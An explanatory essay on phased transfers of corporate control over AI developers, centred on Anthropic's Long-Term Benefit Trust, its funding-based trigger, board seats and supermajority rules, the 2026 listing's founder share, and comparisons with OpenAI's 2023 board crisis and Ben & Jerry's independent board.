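# Designing time-phased transfers of control over AI developers

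## What it means to transfer control of an AI developer in stages

A phased transfer of control is a rule, fixed in advance, that moves power over a company from one group of holders to another in steps. Control here means the power to elect and remove the company's directors and to approve or block changes to its charter, the founding document that sets its classes of shares and their rights. Some technology companies use such a rule to end their founders' extra votes after a number of years. In AI, the aim is instead to bring in safety overseers, who are people or a body without a financial stake, given power over a developer to protect safety or the public interest. The leading example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the trust's designers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how the trust was to elect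 one of five directors, then two, then three.

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, founders of AI companies doubt that the profit motive will control the risks of their own products. They also need very large sums from investors. A phased transfer tries to avoid giving untested safety overseers control on the first day, when the company is young and depends on outside capital. It also tries to avoid leaving safety permanently to the goodwill of whoever holds the votes.

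### The layers of control

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines who has power over them. That power starts with the votes attached to shares. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives each share one vote unless the company's charter sets a different rule, and the Code's *Stock and Dividends* allows a company to issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights.

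Shareholders elect directors, normally once a year. The default rule is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes win, whatever their share of the total. A holder with more than half the votes therefore fills every seat open to the general vote, and a holder with 49% may fill none. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a charter may also reserve particular seats for one class of stock, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Reserving seats is the most important device for safety overseers, because a single share with no claim on profits can carry the right to choose most of a board.

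A company's directors manage the business, or supervise the people who do, and act by majority vote. Shareholders must consent to some major transactions, as the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains, but business decisions generally belong to the board. Directors and the officers under them ordinarily decide whether to train a larger model, delay a release or dismiss the chief executive. Safety overseers who elect directors therefore have only indirect control over these decisions. They can pick people who seem likely to take safety seriously and replace those who disappoint them, but they cannot order a release stopped unless the charter or a contract separately gives them that power.

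The charter sits above all of this because it fixes the rules for everything else. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* normally requires the board to propose an amendment and a majority of all outstanding votes, not just the votes cast, to approve it. Any class of stock whose special rights the amendment would harm must also approve it by a majority of its own votes, so the holder of a special class can veto a reduction in its rights. A founder who controls the board has a stronger power, because stockholders can't vote on an amendment the board hasn't proposed. A charter may also require a supermajority, a share of votes above one half such as 75% or 85%, and only the same supermajority can then repeal that requirement.

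### How votes part from money

Dual-class stock is stock divided into two or more kinds of shares with different voting power, usually to give founders more votes than their ownership stake would. For example, if a company has 100 shares, the founder might own 20 with ten votes each, and investors the other 80 with one vote each. The founder would then cast 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, while owning 20% of the company.

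| | Shares | Votes at ten per founder share | Votes at one per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 20 | 200 (71%) | 20 (20%) |
| Investors | 80 | 80 (29%) | 80 (80%) |
| Total | 100 | 280 | 100 |

With 71% of the votes, the founder fills every seat open to the general vote and can block any amendment, but needs other shareholders' support to reach a 75% supermajority. The founder can also sell stock and keep a majority of the votes as long as 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, where *f* is the founder's fraction of the shares. This holds for any stake above one eleventh, or about 9%.

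The last column shows the effect of a sunset provision, a charter term that ends extra voting rights on a date or event. The founder's votes fall from 71% to 20% of the total without anyone buying or selling a share. An ordinary sunset gives control to the investors, whose main interest is their return, and does nothing by itself for safety. A phased transfer to safety overseers must name a recipient as well as end the founder's power. This is one reason to be careful when applying research on dual-class companies to AI developers.

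Unequal votes are now common among new listings. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all new listings, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Anthropic went further than the ten-vote share when it listed in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a share sale, describes one share, held by the founders' own company, that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights. Selling or giving away stock does not reduce that percentage.

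### Two legal forms that carry a mission

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires them to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue over this balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Members of the public harmed by the company have no claim under this rule. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve.

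In July 2026, a Delaware court showed how broad that discretion is. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held in the Drakes Landing case that this rule does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026). The board of a public benefit corporation may therefore put safety ahead of money, but almost nobody can make it do so. Whether an AI developer's board prioritizes safety depends mostly on who elects the directors.

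A purpose trust is run to achieve a purpose, not to enrich named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a careless trustee. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so Delaware's statute, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, provides for an "enforcer", whom the trust's terms or a court may appoint. Anthropic's trust gave the right to sue to the company and to certain long-standing stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises the worry that stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who let unsafe and profitable work go ahead.

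### The case for waiting

Founders know the technology, the staff and the reasons behind earlier decisions, and a new holder doesn't acquire that knowledge by receiving a share. Anthropic's filing describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This is weak evidence, because the company is praising its own founders in a document written for people about to buy its shares. The general point is still fair, especially early on, when few outsiders understand what the company is building.

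A second reason is financial. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. People who supply capital on that scale want to know who will be in charge, and they may be reluctant to accept overseers who gain nothing when the company does well.

A shortage of cash can also move control to people nobody planned for. The company in the Drakes Landing case was MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. It needed money quickly to satisfy its existing lenders, and two of them supplied it in return for the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and an option that could raise their ownership from about 25% to about 85%. Control passed through a loan and a governance agreement, and Cooley notes that no merger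 took place. An AI developer could lose its safety overseers the same way, regardless of its transfer schedule. However, Anthropic raised most of its investment after announcing its trust, so a promised transfer does not necessarily deter investors.

Overseers are usually new to the job. Morley and colleagues, lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, write that the company sees it as "a kind of modest experiment". Legal power also does not guarantee the standing to use it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and how a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later. Overseers who start with one or two seats have time to learn the business and earn some trust before anything depends on them alone.

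### The case against waiting for ever

Founders who keep control for long enough become hard to remove, which lawyers call entrenchment. This happens because a founder who controls both the board and the general vote can block any amendment to the charter, so a transfer of control that is not in the charter at the start can be added only with the founder's consent. The original reasons for trusting the founder may also fade over time, as the founder's skills become outdated and other people learn the business.

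In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that unequal voting rights should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the controller vote to extend them. In *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019), Sharfman argues that the law should not require an expiry date. Both papers concern ordinary companies and their shareholders. For an AI developer, the worry about entrenchment is wider, because the people harmed by a founder's bad judgement may own no shares and so have no vote.

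Commercial pressure also builds up while a transfer is pending. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way companies drop their social commitments under market pressure. A bidder may offer a high price for a company because the bidder plans to drop a costly commitment. Each small shareholder knows that their shares will not decide the outcome, so they sell even if they would rather keep the commitment. Directors who expect this drop the commitment themselves so that the bidder has nothing to gain.

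Founder control is a partial defence, since no bidder can buy a company whose founders hold the majority of votes and refuse to sell. Hart and Zingales list dual-class stock among the remedies. This is a reason to let founders keep their votes for a while, though it is in tension with the argument about entrenchment.

But the defence works only against shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater danger in AI comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace. They can threaten to leave or to withhold computing power, so their leverage does not depend on votes. If that is right, moving control to safety overseers will not end the pressure, but the people facing it would at least have no stake in the profits. The pressure is unlikely to ease now that Anthropic is a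 listed company. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that it will spend years asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz is more optimistic about the accounts and finds positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but the $131 billion on hand is still small compared with the computing bill.

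The last reason is specific to AI. A company can usually correct a poor decision about a weak model before it does much damage, but a poor decision about a very capable one may be impossible to reverse. The terms of Anthropic's trust reflect this. Stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent if enough of them agree, and the number required rises over time, partly because, as Morley and colleagues explain, the need for commitment grows with the power of the technology. Capability may also rise faster than a fixed schedule allows for. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If a transfer waits until everyone is comfortable with the overseers, it could come too late for the decisions they were meant to make. Transferring control in stages helps because the founders lose little by giving up a minority of seats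 while the stakes are low, and the overseers get practice before the stakes rise.

### Triggers, and what a designer has to decide

A trigger is the date, event or measurement that makes a step of the transfer take effect. Triggers come in three families.

- **Time or departure.** A step takes effect after a set number of years, or when founders leave. The founders' special share at Anthropic, for instance, lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg reports.
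- **Money.** A step takes effect when the company has raised a certain sum, reached a certain value, or seen the founders' ownership fall below a certain level.
- **Capability.** A step takes effect when the AI can do some specified thing. OpenAI once promised that licences for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", would benefit its nonprofit and humanity at large and not its investors. That promise moved rights in the technology and not votes, but a charter could tie votes to the same kind of test.

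A date is an easy trigger to check, but it stays the same whatever happens. A sum of money is nearly as easy to check, but it tracks commercial success, which may come earlier or later than danger. A capability threshold is closest to what matters, but people will argue about whether the AI has reached it. Designers can combine triggers, as Anthropic's charter did by pairing a fundraising total with a calendar date, whichever came first. The calendar date served as a backstop date, which is the latest date on which a step takes effect if no other trigger has fired.

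Anyone designing a phased transfer has to decide who gets control, and whether they get board seats, a veto over charter changes, or both. The designer also has to decide how long the founders should keep control, how much should move at each step, what condition should trigger each step, and who judges whether the condition has been met.

The fourth is protection against change. Before or after control moves, the parties can renegotiate the agreed terms of the transfer, or the company can recapitalize, changing its classes of shares in ways that can create, extend or end special voting rights. The founders and investors who agree to a transfer in year one will often still hold the votes in year four, when they must first give up something significant, and they may by then have good commercial reasons to want different terms. A class veto or a supermajority rule makes it harder to get those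 terms, but also harder to fix a mistake in the original design.

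## Anthropic's transfer of board control, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic is the only leading AI developer to have completed every step of a phased transfer of board control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to choose most of the directors in November 2024. By May 2026 the trust's appointees held a majority of the board, but they lost it when one of them resigned that month. In November 2026 the company listed its shares and gave its founders extra votes for the first time. The founders now have more power than when the transfer began, although the trust has the seats it was promised.

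### The plan of 2023

In 2021, before the trust existed, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. When Anthropic announced the trust that year, it said it had spent the intervening time improving the legal structure and looking for trustees. At the close of its Series C round, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. This stock carries the right to elect and remove a set number of the five directors, which was to rise from one to two and then three. The same round created a seat for the Series C and later investors, and holders of the ordinary voting stock would fill the fifth seat.

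The trust has seats for five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms, but Morley and colleagues note that the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

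The trust is also entitled to advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous author's reading of the charter, lists among these transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto either action, so to stop one they would have to persuade the directors they appointed. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which seems right only in this indirect sense.

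Anthropic's case for the trust starts from the harm a company can do to people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate their terms with a company, but the general public can't, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public on an unprecedented scale. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider those effects but are accountable only to stockholders. The trust was meant to make a majority of directors accountable to someone else as well.

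Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing in the trustees' power. It wanted to be able to correct an experimental structure, and it believed a young company works best with streamlined governance, while a mature one affects society more and needs more checks. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business. Its example of their proper work was making sure that leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market.

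### The $6 billion trigger

Anthropic did not at first publish the exact conditions for each step. They came out when Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The charter set the "Final Phase-In Date" as the earlier of two dates:

- the close of business on 24 May 2027, or
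- eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total.

The 2027 date was the backstop, and it matches the company's public promise that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The company met the funding condition before that date. The trust could elect a second director from July 2024 and a third from November 2024, about thirty months before the backstop. Counting back eight months from November puts the board's determination in about March 2024, when Amazon invested a further $2.75 billion.

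The trigger was the board's determination that the money had arrived, not the arrival itself. The trust did not yet have even its second seat when the board made that determination, so the people who stood to lose control also judged whether the condition had been met. They could have delayed until May 2027 at the latest, but they seem to have acted promptly. The eight months' delay gave the trustees some time to find suitable directors, but they needed much more.

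### Filling the seats

The trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the appointment of Jay Kreps until May 2024. By then two of the original five trustees had left: Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, in April 2024. Stein-Perlman complained in mid-2024 that the trust had replaced neither of them. Nobody has publicly explained the delay in electing a director, but part-time trustees who are short of colleagues may well be slow to recruit directors.

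The trust gained its majority with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's announcement stated that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". The board then had seven members. Three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust's four were Kreps, Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell. Kreps was still a director at the time and, according to loops, stepped down in May 2026, so the appointment came no later than that month. It came up to eighteen months after the trust became entitled to a majority.

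After Kreps left, the trust had three of the six sitting directors. It had still not filled the vacancy in late October, three weeks before the company listed. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had an extra vote to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so his side would have won any ordinary vote that split the board evenly. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would have left him in office anyway.

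Even a full set of trust appointees did not always have enough votes. For certain matters listed in a confidential agreement with investors, earlier versions of the charter required the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of all directors, a rule that loops also describes. Three directors out of five are 60%, and four out of seven are 57%, so the trust's appointees needed the support of at least one other director. The rule had been removed from the charter by the autumn of 2026, but the confidential agreement may still give the investors' director some special powers.

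### What it took to change the trust's powers

Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to undo but still open to correction, and expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. Without this cut-off, trustees who had chosen most of the directors could have rewritten their own terms with the help of people they had appointed.

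The company called the stockholders' power to act without the trustees' consent a "failsafe". The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained specified the majorities needed to use this power. Stockholders could act through a single vote of all voting shares except the trust's, or through separate votes of three groups. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the final step of the transfer.

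| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote of all voting shares except Class T | 75% | 85% |
| Or all three separate votes: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

In a single vote at 85%, any holders of more than 15% of the votes can block a change to the trust. With separate votes, the founders, the Series A investors and the later investors each have a veto, but a change needs fewer votes in total. For example, suppose that the founders held 40 votes, the Series A investors 20 and the later investors 40. Before November 2025, the three groups could have changed the trust with 21, 11 and 21 votes, or 53 out of 100. From November 2025, they would have needed 30, 10 and 30, or 70 out of 100. These higher thresholds took effect only after the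 trust had been entitled to a board majority for a year, during which bare majorities of the three groups were enough.

A change to these parts of the charter also needed the agreement of 75% of the board. This gave the trust a second protection, but only if it had filled its seats. On a board of five with three trust appointees, four directors would have had to agree, including at least two of the trust's. On a board of seven with four appointees, six would have had to agree, including at least three of the trust's. The trust's slow appointments reduced this protection as well as its influence. In mid-2024 Kreps was its only appointee, and the other directors could have reached 75% without him.

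### The claim that the trust may be powerless

Before the figures were public, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that the trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had said that supermajorities could override the trustees, but not how large they had to be. Amazon and Google had invested heavily, and a few profit-minded investors might have held enough votes between them. They might never need to use their power, because trustees who knew about it could hold back to avoid provoking them. Stein-Perlman also took the company's silence as a bad sign, since it could easily have published the percentages if they were reassuring.

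One commenter on the post argued that a power others can limit is still a power, just as a US president has real power even though Congress can override a veto. The commenter would have called the trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another commenter put the chance that the trust was powerless above 10%. Those on Stein-Perlman's side pointed to OpenAI, whose board had every legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last. A third commenter suggested that Anthropic might be keeping quiet because the terms were strong and would worry investors.

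Later evidence has weakened the claim. The thresholds were well above a simple majority of all votes, except on the route through separate groups, where the founders had to agree. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares, so they could not have led a stockholder revolt. Stein-Perlman had also worried about some stockholders' right to enforce the trust, but later heard from an independent source that this right is normal in Delaware and matters only if trustees break the rules. After trying to work out who held which shares, Stein-Perlman tentatively judged the thresholds to be "super reasonable".

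It is still unclear how the failsafe would work. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, describe a single set of amendment processes that spans the charter, the trust agreement and the company's contracts with the trust. But loops found nothing in the charter of September 2026 that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar tension in the older charter. Delaware law would also normally give the trust a class veto, because it is the only holder of Class T. The failsafe therefore probably depends on the trust agreement, which could require the trustees to accept a change once enough stockholders had voted for it. The agreement was still undisclosed in late October 2026, according to Bilanz.

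The drafters were probably right about whether stockholders had such a power, so "powerless" was too strong a word for the trust, and "independent" would have been too. Until November 2025, founders and investors could overrule the trust fairly easily if they acted together, but it was much harder for investors to do so without the founders.

### The founders' share and the listing

In 2026 Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, whose votes could have outnumbered the founders'. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would receive extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had not had such votes before. Anthropic then asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders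 Ahead of IPO*.

The result was the Class F share, a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. The founders hold it through their own company, the Founder LLC. Under Anthropic's filing of 26 October, the share's votes count in the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. Those votes are not diluted when Anthropic issues more stock or when the founders give stock away. The protection for gifts matters in practice because, as Lichtenberg reports, each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding.

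The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote the share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. If public shareholders favoured a proposal by 60 to 40, the founders' 50.1% would also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass as if the founders had no special share. A serious dispute among the founders, perhaps over safety, would therefore leave the decision to investors. That seems an odd result for a company that created the share to protect its mission from investors, although a deadlock does not affect the trust's own seats.

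Once fewer than three founders remain and the Class F share lapses, public shareholders would elect the three directors whose seats the founders now fill, and the trust would keep its four seats. KSL reports that the board would then also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Staggered terms make it harder for a buyer of shares to replace the board quickly. The founders' departure would in effect trigger a second transfer, but it would add no seats for safety overseers. Mowshowitz still expects the trust to run the company then, because it would be the largest single force in board elections.

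Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for investors that draws on the final prospectus of 18 November, reports that the company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.34 billion. Google, NVIDIA and five other companies bought a further $26 billion of Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them.

The listing changed the balance on the board without taking a seat from the trust. Before it, ordinary stockholders elected two directors and the preferred stockholders, who were outside investors, elected one. Afterwards all three seats were decided by a general vote, in which the founders have 50.1%, so outside investors lost the only seat they could fill by themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the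 company's governance. If so, most of that pressure will have to come through the share price, the press or the staff, since public shareholders can't outvote the founders if the founders vote together.

### Who decides what after the listing

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing four of the seven directors | The trust, subject to a check on one seat |
| Electing the other three directors | Stockholders generally, so the founders if most of them agree |
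| Shareholder proposals and other general votes | The same |
| Choosing new trustees | The sitting trustees, after consulting the company |
| Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Releasing or withholding a model | Management, under the board's supervision |

The last row matters most for safety and is the least definite. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus did not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement that the decision go to the board. A board can always insist on making such a decision, but its members have to know that the decision is pending. The board does have a safety and risk committee, and KSL names its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust appointed.

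The trust cannot always choose or remove one of its four directors, the "designated" director, on its own. If it elects that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits, can refuse its approval and send the question to a vote of the company's employees. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes this rule, relaying a report by TechCrunch. Employees other than the founders receive a special stock, Class E, for voting on a few limited matters, presumably including this one.

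The trust freely chooses three directors and the founders, when they agree, elect another three, so the seventh, the designated director, can decide who has the majority. If the committee and the employees both opposed the trust's choice for that seat, the trust could not be sure of a majority for anything the founders resisted. The employees have reasons to care about safety, and many of them may know more about the models than the trustees do. But they also own stock in the company, or hope to, and trustees are not allowed to have that kind of interest.

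### Who can overrule or end the trust

Mowshowitz concluded after reading the filing that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. They could do this at least partly through the vote on the designated director. Public shareholders cannot overrule the trust alone, because they have at most 49.9% of the general vote and no vote on the trust's seats.

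It is less clear whether a supermajority of stockholders can still end the arrangement. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that this investor power was the main difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's was preferable. But the 75% and 85% thresholds applied when the company had founders' stock and several series of preferred stock. The listed company has five classes of common stock, so judging the trust today requires finding the new thresholds. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards them, no supermajority is possible without the founders. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure would be very difficult and would need agreement from several parties.

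The trust could also end by consent. Its Class T share has no expiry date, but the company has planned for the share disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL reports that the directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This safeguard is weak because few people could sue to enforce those provisions.

Mowshowitz also criticizes the makeup of the trust. He thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership partly supports this view. The four trustees at the time of the filing were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety. Christiano, who did make his career in the field,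 joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

Anthropic would answer that safety is only part of the trustees' job. Anthropic (2026) described the trust as helping it balance commercial success with public good, and emphasized Bernanke's knowledge of economic upheaval when announcing his appointment. Shah has described the trust's role as appointing directors who will keep that balance. Experienced outsiders may also be better than specialists at hiring and dismissing executives, which is a board's main power. Still, trustees without technical knowledge depend on others to tell them when a model is dangerous, and the company controls much of the information they would need. Frazier called the choice of five people for such consequential work "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

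## Choosing who receives control and which powers they get

Anthropic gave its trust the right to choose directors and little else. Control of a company consists of several powers, and a charter or contract can transfer each one separately, so a designer could choose differently. This choice comes before any schedule, because even a timely transfer achieves little if someone else can easily bypass the power the new holders receive. Overseers at OpenAI and at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's used their powers against the wishes of investors and lost in both cases.

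### The powers a company can hand over

The smallest power is a right to information. It lets overseers learn what the company is planning while they can still object, and they need it to use any other power well. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter 2026, Harvard Law School) reports that OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards, although they legally controlled the company. Managers can defeat the right by telling overseers late, or by sending them so many documents that they miss the important one. The Anthropic charter that Fried and Reiter read gave the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions, which is hardly long enough to find an independent expert. A better clause would list the events that require notice, such as the start of a large training run, and let overseers question staff directly.

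A veto on named safety decisions lets overseers stop a release, or a change to the company's safety policy, without running the company. Since 2025 the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation has been able to halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Managers can try to avoid a veto by describing a new model as an update to an old one, or by dividing a risky launch into steps that each look harmless. Fried and Reiter point out that many AI projects raise some question of safety, so a veto's wording could cover very little or nearly everything, depending on who interprets it. The overseers should therefore decide what falls within the veto. Even then, they can only use it to block decisions, and cannot make the company do something new, such as spend more on safety research.

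A few board seats give overseers a vote, a place in the discussion and access to the board's papers. But the other directors can outvote the overseers' appointees, settle matters before the meeting or pass the work to a committee that excludes them. A minority becomes much stronger if the charter requires a supermajority for particular decisions. Under a 75% rule like Anthropic's, two directors on a board of seven can block a decision.

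With a board majority, the overseers' appointees can set policy and propose charter amendments, and they can usually replace the chief executive. Their opponents may add seats to dilute that majority. Before its listing, Anthropic's charter guarded against this by requiring the trust's consent to any change in the number of directors, unless the trust filled at least half of the new seats. If the board had grown from seven to nine without the trust's consent, a trust with four seats would have ended up with at least five. No clause can prevent appointees from gradually adopting the managers' views, so overseers need to be able to replace them at any time without giving a reason.

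The power to remove the chief executive usually comes with a board majority, but a contract can separate the two. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it kept the right to appoint the chief executive and gave other powers to an independent board. The chief executive hires and directs everyone below, so the power to remove them has the most effect on a company's daily work. But a dismissal lasts only if the staff, investors and suppliers the company cannot replace will work with the successor.

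A veto over charter changes protects all the other powers, since the owners could otherwise remove them by amendment. Owners can sometimes get the same result without changing the charter, by selling the assets, merging the company, moving its work elsewhere or changing the bylaws, the rules beneath the charter. Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost a decision through a transfer of assets and later lost their seats through a change to the bylaws.

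### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had nearly all of these powers in 2023. It controlled the operating company, chose its own members and had no duty to make money for investors. OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Press reports also described worries that he was commercializing products too fast, and a clash over a paper in which Toner had criticized OpenAI's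 approach to safety and praised Anthropic. The sixth director, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

The board first made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman. On 22 November the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to step down, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

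No court or shareholder vote overruled the board. Microsoft's offer was probably decisive, because it let employees leave without giving up their work or their income. Many also held OpenAI equity that they stood to lose if the company collapsed. During the crisis Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One replied that destroying it could be consistent with the board's mission. That may have been right under nonprofit law, but it was useless as a threat, because the staff would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, where the board had no power.

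Overseers who plan to use this power need a successor who has agreed to serve, an explanation they can publish on the first day, and some idea of how the staff and the main computing supplier will react. OpenAI's directors seem to have had none of these. Better preparation might not have saved them, because consulting more people would have made Altman more likely to hear of the plan and organize against it.

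### Ben & Jerry's and a veto that the owner avoided

The overseers at Ben & Jerry's had much narrower powers. Under the 2000 agreement, independent directors held nine of the eleven board seats, chose their own successors and could be removed only by one another. They oversaw the company's social mission and brand, and could block any trademark licence they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and the choice of chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

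In July 2021 the board decided not to renew Avi Zinger's licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors objected to sales in the West Bank, and Israeli law did not allow Zinger to refuse customers there while selling in Israel. Without the directors' agreement, the chief executive added a line to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The website's staff answered to the chief executive, so the board had to send its own statement to NBC.

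The decision was expensive for Unilever. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell its securities. Fried and Reiter put the fall in its market value at almost $10 billion over a very short period, while *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts it at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time.

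The directors did not get what they wanted either. In June 2022, while the old licence was still running, Unilever settled a lawsuit Zinger had brought and gave him the Hebrew and Arabic brand rights he needed to keep selling in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely. The directors could veto a licence, so Unilever transferred the rights outright. The directors sued, but the case ended in a confidential settlement, without a final court ruling on whether the transfer had broken the 2000 agreement.

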